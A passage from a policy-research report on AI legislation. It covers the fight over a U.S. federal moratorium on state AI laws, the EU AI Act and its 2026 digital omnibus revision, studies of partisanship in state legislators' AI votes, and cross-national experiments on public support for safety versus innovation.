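Each of these tools has limits. A lawsuit challenges one law at a time, and the government must prove that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. The broadband condition resembles the one the Senate had just removed, so a state that lost money could argue that the Commerce Department was imposing a condition Congress had refused to enact. A disclosure standard would preempt state laws only if Congress had already given the commission power over AI models.

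Jung counts xAI's lawsuit against Colorado as the task force's first win, although the parties requested the order that paused enforcement. The administration may have achieved more through political pressure, since bills in Utah and Florida stalled after White House officials opposed them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens." Several later bills combine preemption with federal safety duties.

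### Which arguments did the work

The negotiations show better than the final vote which objections the moratorium's supporters took seriously, because supporters made concessions only on some of them. Cruz offered exemptions for laws protecting children and musicians, which won Blackburn's support for about a day. He did not offer to let states choose their own AI rules or to exempt laws on catastrophic risk. The deal then collapsed over whether the exemptions would work. This suggests that Blackburn, whose vote was the most important, was mainly concerned with protecting children and performers.

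The argument for states' authority probably mattered more in building the coalition, because it let Republican governors and attorneys general oppose a plan from their own party's leaders without calling for stricter regulation of business. These officials also put pressure on Blackburn, who told the Senate that she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. But federalism alone is a weak explanation, because Blackburn was willing to override state laws once federal protections were in place.

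Concern about catastrophic risk seems to have had little effect on the outcome. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and considers that risk the most important, concluded that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about." Greene's remarks are an exception, but she could not vote in the Senate.

Votes on different versions of the moratorium would help separate these motives. The table gives the expected vote of a senator who cares about only one of them.

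| Proposal | Children's safety | States' authority | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium that fully exempts state child-safety laws | Yes | No | No |
| Moratorium with strict federal rules on catastrophic risk, but no exemption for child-safety laws | No | No | Yes |
| Moratorium with both the exemption and the federal rules | Yes | No | Yes |

A roll call on the Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have roughly served as the first test, although doubts about its exemptions would have made the result harder to interpret. Private vote counts from before the collapse would also help, especially if they recorded each senator's reasons. Senators' phone logs from that weekend could also show whether callers talked about children, states' rights or "AI amnesty," and whether senators changed position before or after the calls.

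## Bill records: the European Union's AI Act and its later revision

Governors, the White House and the dispute over state law determined much of what happened to the American bills. The European Union (EU) makes law differently, so if broad AI duties passed there and were then weakened before they took effect, as in Colorado, American institutions cannot fully explain that pattern. In the EU, the European Commission, its executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, made up of elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then agree on one text, usually in closed negotiations called trilogues.

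### Product-safety law with a rights aim

Under Article 1, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is meant to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" and other public interests.

The AI Act takes its legal form from EU product safety law, which has long required the makers of elevators, toys and medical devices to show that a product meets essential requirements before they sell it. The act extends this method to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of products that already need outside inspection, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits.

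Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A system that follows an official technical standard is legally presumed to comply. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the check itself.

This process addresses rights through its data requirements, which make providers look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use most Annex III systems. Banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health policies have the same duty. The assessment must cover who could be affected, what harm could follow and what the organisation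 would do about it.

Under the AI Act, the developer of the hiring program in the Colorado example would have to look for bias in the data. A city government that used the program would have to assess the risk to applicants' rights, but an ordinary private employer would not. Colorado's 2024 law would have required that employer to do an impact assessment.

Technical standards suit safety better than rights. Engineers can measure how often a braking system fails to detect a pedestrian. But a standards committee has no special authority to decide how large a gap between men and women a hiring program may produce, because that is partly a legal and moral question.

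### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. That approach fitted general-purpose models badly, because the same model can write poems, screen job applicants and help with laboratory work. By autumn 2023 the negotiators had agreed on a tiered approach with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, then objected.

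Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) accepts that AI needs regulation but asks for a framework that "fosters innovation and competition." The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They wanted codes of conduct for the underlying models, with no penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters in an interview quoted by DailyAI that the EU had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide."

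The AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, pressed for lighter rules. The German AI Association (2023) argued in July that Europe needed systems that could compete with American and Chinese ones, and that the draft act covered "almost any kind of advanced software."

France, Germany and Italy opposed Parliament's idea of binding only the largest providers, most of them American, because customers might then trust smaller European companies less, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The three governments were therefore not simply asking for an advantage over American companies.

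The case for regulating applications is that harm depends heavily on context, which the company using a model knows best. But every business that builds on a model inherits any dangerous flaw in it, and usually cannot retrain the model or see how its developer tested it. A law that covered only applications would give the duty to address these flaws to the companies least able to do so.

Germany, France and Italy could have blocked the act if one more government had joined them. The Council normally needs the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, and these three countries have nearly half the population. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that the disagreement threatened to derail the act.

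### How the systemic-risk duties survived

Negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023, that kept two tiers of binding duties and made the codes a way to comply with them. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

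The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The Commission can also designate models below that line, using criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, includes problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. Developers have to judge how this concern applies to their own models.

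Parliament secured enforceable duties. The governments secured a threshold that spared most European companies, along with codes that industry would help write. The innovation argument narrowed the duties but did not remove them.

Parliament approved the act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on May 21, according to European Sources Online. In the March vote, MEPs had to choose between the negotiated package and no act, so the margin does not show how many supported it for its safety provisions, its rights provisions or its common market.

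### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone them and amend other parts of the act. An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. The middle column below describes the 2024 act, and the right-hand column follows the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as signed in July.

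| Subject | 2024 act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028 |
| Safety components | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people |
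| Staff training | Companies ensure sufficient AI literacy | Companies support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from December 2026 |

The delay can become permanent for some systems. A company that first sells a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it does not change the design significantly. For example, a hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting the rules.

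One change lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could reduce discrimination, but with some loss of privacy.

Legislators added the ban on sexual deepfake systems during the negotiations, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. It covers systems built to make such images and general systems that foreseeably produce them because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026).

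The omnibus comes closest to a liberty framing in its justification for this ban. In Recital 14, EU legislators acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, both protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but defend it as "closely tailored" and proportionate. Montana's right-to-compute act also requires narrow tailoring, but the EU legislators weighed these freedoms without any special right to computing.

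### The argument over simplification

In Recital 2, legislators said they were making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. They blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. They framed the changes as helping innovation and denied any conflict with safety or rights. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), likewise presents the changes as support for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place.

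The claim is hard to accept as written, because for sixteen months people rejected for a job or a loan with the help of an AI system will lack protections they were due to receive under the 2024 act. The loss is smaller than it looks, since those protections would have helped few of them without standards to explain the duties and authorities able to enforce them. Late standards explain the postponement but not the weaker training duty, which has no end date and which legislators justified by the burden on smaller companies.

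Digital-rights advocates thought the revision went too far. Koever (2026), writing for the German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described the May deal as watering down the act. Trade unionists made a more specific objection. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show why. The brake would still count as a safety component, because its failure endangers people, but the safeguards now depend on what the Commission writes into machinery law by August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until then, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

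Others thought the changes too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called them "more cosmetic than real" because the demanding high-risk duties would still apply, only later. Businesses complained about the EU's wider campaign to cut red tape, which includes the AI revision. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico interviewed found the campaign too slow and complicated. A representative of BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, said the campaign was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

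### The votes on the omnibus

Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Talks with the Council then stalled in April over AI in products already covered by safety law, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, but the two sides reached a deal on May 7.

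On June 16 Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
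| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Support fell by 146 votes between the two roll calls, although the case for simplification changed little. The three groups furthest to the right supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. Nationality mattered too, since 57 of the 73 French members who voted abstained. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that the French Socialists and the French members of Renew largely abstained, against the majority of their groups. Some members may have abstained because they wanted deeper cuts and others because they wanted fewer, and abstaining carried little risk when the deal was sure to pass.

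The support of most Greens is also ambiguous. They may have accepted the delay, or they may have disliked it but voted yes to get the deepfake ban. Members also had a reason to vote yes that was unrelated to either argument. If the revision had failed, the original duties would have begun within seven weeks, before the standards were ready. Colorado's legislators faced a similar deadline when they replaced their law in May.

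The Council approved the text on June 29. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it took effect on July 27, six days before the original duties would have started.

### Europe and the American pattern

Both Colorado and the EU enacted broad duties on AI used in decisions about people, then softened or postponed them before they applied. Compliance costs and missing guidance can therefore weaken such a law without a governor's veto, a lawsuit or White House pressure. The EU revision was milder because it kept the high-risk duties and the fundamental-rights assessment, while Colorado repealed its duty of care and impact assessments. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the fundamental-rights assessment until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

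The omnibus did not delay the duties on systemic risk. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, and that a group of civil-society organizations, MEPs and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules in full. These duties already applied when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and they bind few companies, most of them American. European legislators therefore had less reason to worry about the cost to firms at home, whatever they thought of the risk. For these reasons, the absence of a delay is weak evidence that catastrophic safety is a more durable framing than rights.

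Europe offers little evidence about the federalism framing. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and its internal-market purpose is an argument against a patchwork of national rules. Unlike the moratorium in Congress, the act set detailed common rules, so nobody had to choose between uniformity and protection. The omnibus moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, but the rules remained common to all member states.

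The EU also lacks the competing AI bills found in the American states, since the Commission alone proposes laws and negotiators settle most disputes in closed trilogues before a final vote. Drafts from those trilogues, showing which government or political group gave up each provision and what it got in return, would be better evidence of the arguments' influence than either of Parliament's final votes.

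## Studies of state legislators: votes, testimony and a field experiment

The EU's closed negotiations leave little record of which arguments persuaded anyone. American state legislatures are easier to study because they publish roll calls and recordings of hearings, and researchers can write to legislators directly. Political scientists have analyzed votes on AI bills, followed the testimony on a few of those bills, surveyed legislators, and run an experiment to test messages on legislators. They did most of this work while AI was a minor subject in most statehouses, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

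### How far apart the parties voted

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) started from a list of 181 AI bills that state legislators introduced between 2018 and 2022. Only 27 became law. The researchers then found 32 roll calls on final passage from 2019 to 2022, with over 1,700 individual votes.

For each roll call they calculated a "party unity" score. Despite the name, it is meant to show how differently Democrats and Republicans voted. For each party, one subtracts the share voting no from the share voting yes. The score is half the distance between the two results:

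score = |(D yes − D no) − (R yes − R no)| ÷ 2

A score of 0 means both parties supported the bill at the same rate, and a score of 1 means every Democrat voted one way and every Republican the other.

The Montana House's final vote on the right to compute came too late for the study, but it illustrates how the score is calculated. The share voting yes minus the share voting no was 1 for Republicans, who voted 58–0, and about −0.85 for Democrats, who voted 3–38. Half the distance between those figures is 0.93, close to the 1 of a pure party-line vote. In the Montana Senate, where nobody voted no, the same bill scores 0.

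A footnote to the article gives a slightly different formula, which removes the minus sign from each party's figure before comparing them. With that formula, the Montana House vote would score only 0.07 and a perfect party-line vote would score 0. The footnote probably contains a misprint, because the researchers wanted to measure how differently the parties voted and this formula cannot do that. If they did use it, a rising score would mean that one party was becoming more united than the other, not that the two were moving apart.

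Early AI votes were, on average, less partisan than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI roll call was more partisan than the average for all roll calls. The gap between the parties also grew faster on AI than on other issues in a statistical model that controlled for lasting differences between states and for divided government.

Parinandi and colleagues do not offer a cause for the rise, and the data would not support one. The 32 roll calls over four years average eight a year, so two or three contentious bills could account for much of the change. The kinds of bills may also have changed. If a legislature votes on an AI task force one year and on discrimination by insurers the next, its score can rise without any member becoming more partisan.

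### Protecting consumers or promoting industry

To see which bills divided the parties, two of the researchers' coders read each bill and sorted it into one of two groups. A bill counted as consumer protection if it aimed to safeguard the public from misuse of AI, prevent illegal discrimination or promote equal opportunity. The second group held all other bills, mostly economic development measures. Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition went into the first group, and a 2020 Utah bill that set up a technology partnership between universities and companies went into the second.

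For the consumer-protection bills, the researchers estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican an 84% chance. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. For the other bills, the researchers found no clear partisan or ideological pattern.

The sample contains only bills that reached a final vote, and legislative leaders rarely schedule one for a bill they expect to fail. This may partly explain why the chance of a yes vote was as high as 84%. If a Republican majority disliked a bill enough to leave it in committee, its members' opposition does not appear in the data. The 16-percentage-point gap therefore probably understates how far the parties disagreed.

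The coders also classified the text of the bills, not the speeches. A bill that protects consumers usually places duties on businesses, so Republicans may have objected to the duties rather than the argument for protection. The study shows which kind of bill split the parties, but not whether framing the same bill differently would have won more Republican votes.

Parinandi and colleagues report that states under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to enact an AI law, although the evidence is weak and they found no such link for introducing bills. Jacobson and colleagues, however, cite the article as showing that one party's control of a state government did not explain which states adopted AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues also found that states were less likely to enact AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They suspect that legislators feared seeming to welcome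 a technology that destroys jobs, but they did not test this explanation.

### What legislators told a survey

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They received 129 responses, a rate of about 2%. The respondents came from 44 states, not including California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The respondents were also probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

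The researchers asked legislators to choose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address." The second was that those risks are "a major concern" and that innovators need to take them more seriously. Seventy-three percent chose the second. This suggests that most respondents put the risks first, but the question offered no option for legislators who thought the benefits were tremendous and the risks hard to manage.

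| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |

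The parties gave similar answers about AI's social and ethical risks in general. They disagreed sharply about the risks of police use of AI and autonomous weapons, and about whether government should formally regulate AI. Most Republicans wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI.

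The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real difference of 15 points between the parties could easily go undetected. Their similar answers on social and ethical risks therefore do not prove that they agreed. The gaps on police use and weapons, however, are too large to be due to chance.

When the survey asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, members of both parties on average ranked academic researchers second out of seven groups. The case studies show how witnesses from companies and academia could affect a bill.

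### How Idaho's bill won a unanimous vote

Judges in some states use software to estimate whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. In 2019, Rep. Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored HB 118 to regulate these programs. The original bill would have required proof that a program was free of bias.

At the House committee hearing, supporters of the bill warned that the software could bring racial bias into decisions about release. Rep. Hartgen disputed that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's criminal defense attorneys, also opposed the bill. He argued that the bail system already treated defendants without money unfairly, and that the bill would obstruct a reform of that system in order to prevent "a theoretical potential problem."

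Chaney responded by changing his argument. He now told the committee that the main concern was that no one could know how much weight the software gave each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, called transparency "the heart and most important piece of this bill." In closing, Chaney again said that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box."

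The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney then offered to work with others on an amendment, and legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias. The final bill let the public inspect all documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets. It passed both chambers unanimously.

The order of events helps separate the effect of the argument from that of the amendment. Committee members had already heard the case for transparency when they voted, and the vote was still close. The unanimous votes came only after the amendment. This suggests that removing the duty accounted for much of the increase in support, although the committee had little time to consider the new argument and later voters may have heard about transparency from the start. A floor vote on the original text, with Chaney's new argument, would have been a better test.

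Testimony and the bail industry's interests also helped the bill. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used to make Medicaid decisions, and the example interested some legislators who had opposed regulating pretrial software. The bail industry had reason to support the bill because courts that rely on risk scores may release more people without bail, which reduces bail insurers' business. Republicans could therefore side with an established industry while voting for regulation.

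### Two hiring bills in Illinois

Illinois legislators passed HB 2557 in 2019 with support from both parties. The bill required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support. Rep. Davidsmeyer, a Republican, checked on the House floor that the bill only required employers to inform people, and called it a good "personal protection bill."

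Two years later, HB 53 amended the law. It required employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they considered, interviewed and hired if they relied only on AI to decide which applicants got an in-person interview. The bill had no means of enforcement, and Rep. Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water." Some legislators still saw the reports as an unacceptable burden on small businesses. The bill passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no.

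The debate had moved from privacy to racial bias, and the requirement on employers had grown from a notice to a report. Either change could explain the Republican votes against the bill. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the 2019 agreement was shallow anyway. Republicans could accept a notice because it cost employers little and implied that using AI in hiring was legitimate, while Democrats could treat it as a first step toward stronger rules. Rep. Flowers, a Democrat, worried that a notice alone would do nothing about discrimination and would give employers cover.

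### Insurance and facial recognition in Colorado

Colorado legislators voted along party lines on SB 169, a 2021 insurance bill, after a hearing at which ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial bias there was in insurance and whether AI was responsible for any of it.

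The following year, Colorado legislators passed SB 113, which paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. Several Republicans voted for the bill, including some who had spoken against the insurance bill. Their votes complicate the lesson from Illinois, since a temporary ban on purchases is a stronger measure than the self-testing that the insurance bill required.

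This time the witnesses included six academics, who testified on the accuracy and bias of facial recognition and all supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Users of the technology were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause, while the director of an information-sharing group argued that responsible use could improve public safety. Racial discrimination was only one of several problems discussed.

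The bill also restricted government agencies, whereas the insurance bill had regulated private companies. A Republican who wants limited government could consistently support the first and oppose the second. Because the two bills differed in so many ways, the comparison cannot show that the academics or the broader set of arguments won the Republican votes.

### Choosing the policy area

Jacobson and colleagues see several of these cases as examples of subsystem shopping, in which advocates attach a new issue to the policy area most favorable to them. A policy subsystem consists of the legislators, officials and interest groups who regularly deal with one area, such as insurance or policing, and their usual ways of arguing about it. Advocates can choose among policy areas for AI because it does not clearly belong to any one of them. In "venue shopping," by contrast, advocates choose an institution,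 such as a court or a particular committee.

The sponsors of Colorado's facial recognition bill covered both schools and police, so the debate extended beyond crime. In Idaho, Chaney presented risk assessment as a question about technology in society, and the Medicaid example connected it to how the state uses algorithms. Both approaches moved the discussion away from criminal justice, where the parties already had fixed positions.

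The idea is plausible but easy to apply after the fact, because one can usually find some policy area whose politics seem to explain why a bill passed comfortably. Testing it would require comparing how often sponsors failed with and without the tactic. Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted bills, and they caution that they could not observe cases in which partisan conflict stopped a bill. Other sponsors may have switched to transparency and lost.

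The same caution applies to their suggestion that a vaguely defined problem may help a first AI law pass. They add that vagueness could make the law harder to implement.

### An experiment by email

In all of these cases, the sponsors chose their own arguments. Schiff and Schiff, who also worked on the survey and case studies, instead assigned messages to legislators at random. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all in the country, with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar that December.

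Each legislator received one of six messages. They apparently combined three kinds of content with two framings:

- **Basic information:** a short description of the think tank and a link to its website, for comparison.
- **Expert information:** neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- **A narrative:** a story, for example about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

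One framing stressed AI's effects on the economy and international competition, and the other stressed its social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Narratives and expert information each raised engagement by about 30% relative to the basic message. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the basic message, about 130 would have responded to a narrative or expert information. The economic and ethical framings were equally effective among legislators of both parties.

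The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the roll calls. But clicks don't show how legislators would vote or what they think about AI. One legislator might open a story about China because she wants to regulate AI, and another because he opposes regulation. In many offices, an aide reads the email. The experiment shows that either framing can get a busy office to look at a message about AI. It did not test the liberty framing or the alignment concern.

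Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 46 states enacted at least one in 2025 alone, so the legislators most likely to respond may now be scarce. Those who have already voted on several AI bills may be harder to interest with a story or a fact sheet.

Experiments on other subjects suggest how to study votes more directly. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes working with a caucus in a Southern state legislature and meeting with about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills they were briefed on with their positions on the rest. A similar study of AI would brief every participant on the same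 bill, vary only the argument for it, and record how each one voted.

### Whether the early agreement lasted

Parinandi told Grossmann in *Making AI policy* (2025) that his study was "already dated" because its data ended in 2022. No one appears to have published a similar analysis of state roll calls for 2025 or 2026. Surveys, sponsorship records and individual votes provide partial evidence for those years.

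Local Republican officials became much more favorable to AI regulation after ChatGPT's release. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. These officials do not vote on state bills, but their answers suggest that the partisan trend of 2019 to 2022 did not simply continue.

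Democrats have introduced most state AI bills. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 173 AI bills from Democratic sponsors in 2025, 84 from Republicans and three from both. Enacted laws look more bipartisan. Brennen found sponsors from both parties on 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. These figures include cosponsors, who may only have added their names. If only primary sponsors are counted, the shares drop to 11% and 7%.

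Brennen also found that the two parties were increasingly legislating on the same subjects, even when they did so separately. Only two states, both under Democratic control, enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had enacted such laws by July. Both parties also passed limits on health insurers' use of AI and on AI-enabled pricing. They still disagreed about details. Republican chatbot bills were more likely than Democratic ones to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

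Some recent roll calls vary considerably when scored with the party-unity formula. They are not a representative sample, because they include only votes for which the party totals are known or nobody voted no.

| Roll call | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 on discrimination, House, 2024 | 39–6 | 2–16 | 0.76 |
| California SB 1047 on frontier models, Assembly, 2024 | 46–7 | 2–9 | 0.69 |
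| Montana SB 212 on the right to compute, House, 2025 | 3–38 | 58–0 | 0.93 |
| Illinois SB 315 on frontier models, House, 2026 | No votes against | No votes against | 0 |
| New York bill on AI companions and minors, Senate, 2026 | No votes against | No votes against | 0 |

The two frontier bills scored very differently on partisanship, so a bill's subject alone does not determine how partisan the vote will be. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while the Illinois law requires plans, reports and audits. This difference fits the survey, in which Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to favor formal regulation.

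The New York result is weaker evidence than it seems. The New York State Senate (2026) passed the companion bill 60–0 on June 4, but in the same session it also passed a bill on educational materials about prescription drugs 60–0. A bill requiring AI companies to attach data on the origin of synthetic content passed 60–1 on May 19, in the same session as a 48–11 vote on ammunition sales, according to another New York State Senate (2026) record. Near-unanimity on AI is informative only if other bills in the same chamber divide its members, which is why Parinandi and colleagues compared AI votes with votes on everything else.

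Much of the recent agreement concerns laws that require little of companies. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific duties on the companies that develop or use AI. The others include budget items, task forces, rules for government agencies and criminal penalties for people who make sexual deepfakes. Hayden sees these laws as evidence of a growing consensus about how to govern AI, but enacted laws are likely to leave out the proposals that divided legislators most.

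Bills about government's own use of AI seem to pass more easily, though in 2025 this was mainly because legislators had settled more of them by October, not because they had rejected the others. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills from that year into three themes. By October, 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (39%) had passed, compared with 15.5% of the bills on transparency and trust, but 80% of the transparency bills were still pending. Among bills that had either passed or failed, the pass rates were much closer, at 88% for governance and roughly 77% for transparency.

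The broad duties to prevent discrimination, which split the parties in Colorado in 2021 and 2024, have mostly disappeared from the agenda. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of these protections in 2026. FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) had already noted a shift from broad frameworks to narrower disclosure rules. Bipartisanship has therefore lasted best where legislators took up limited measures on harms that both parties recognize, such as chatbots that endanger children.

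This shift can make voting look less partisan without bringing the parties closer together. Suppose a legislature considers ten AI bills, five of which would score 0 and five 0.8. If all ten reach the floor, the average score is 0.4. If leaders hold back the five divisive bills the next year, the average drops to 0, even though no member has changed position. To detect this, researchers would need committee votes and the fate of every bill introduced.

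## Polls and experiments on which arguments move the public

Schiff and Schiff could measure only whether legislators clicked a link or came to a webinar. Members of the public will answer longer surveys, so researchers can ask them to weigh one argument against another. In almost every such test, most Americans put safety ahead of innovation, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the other answers offered. Pollsters have seldom tested the liberty framing.

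### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The strongest evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented options, vary several features at random, and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries.

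Respondents compared two proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal's purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI." Proposals also differed in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, and a computer combined the features of each proposal at random. Someone who picks a national safety proposal written by government over an international innovation proposal written by technology firms could be choosing it for its purpose, its author or its level. Across all 256,302 proposals, however, the random combination gave the safety proposals nearly the same mix of authors and levels as the innovation proposals. If people chose the safety proposals more often than chance would explain, the purpose must be the reason.

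Giving a proposal a safety purpose made respondents 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. Each of the other features made a difference of about 3 points. The table gives the effects in points, and an asterisk marks those too small to rule out chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
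| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

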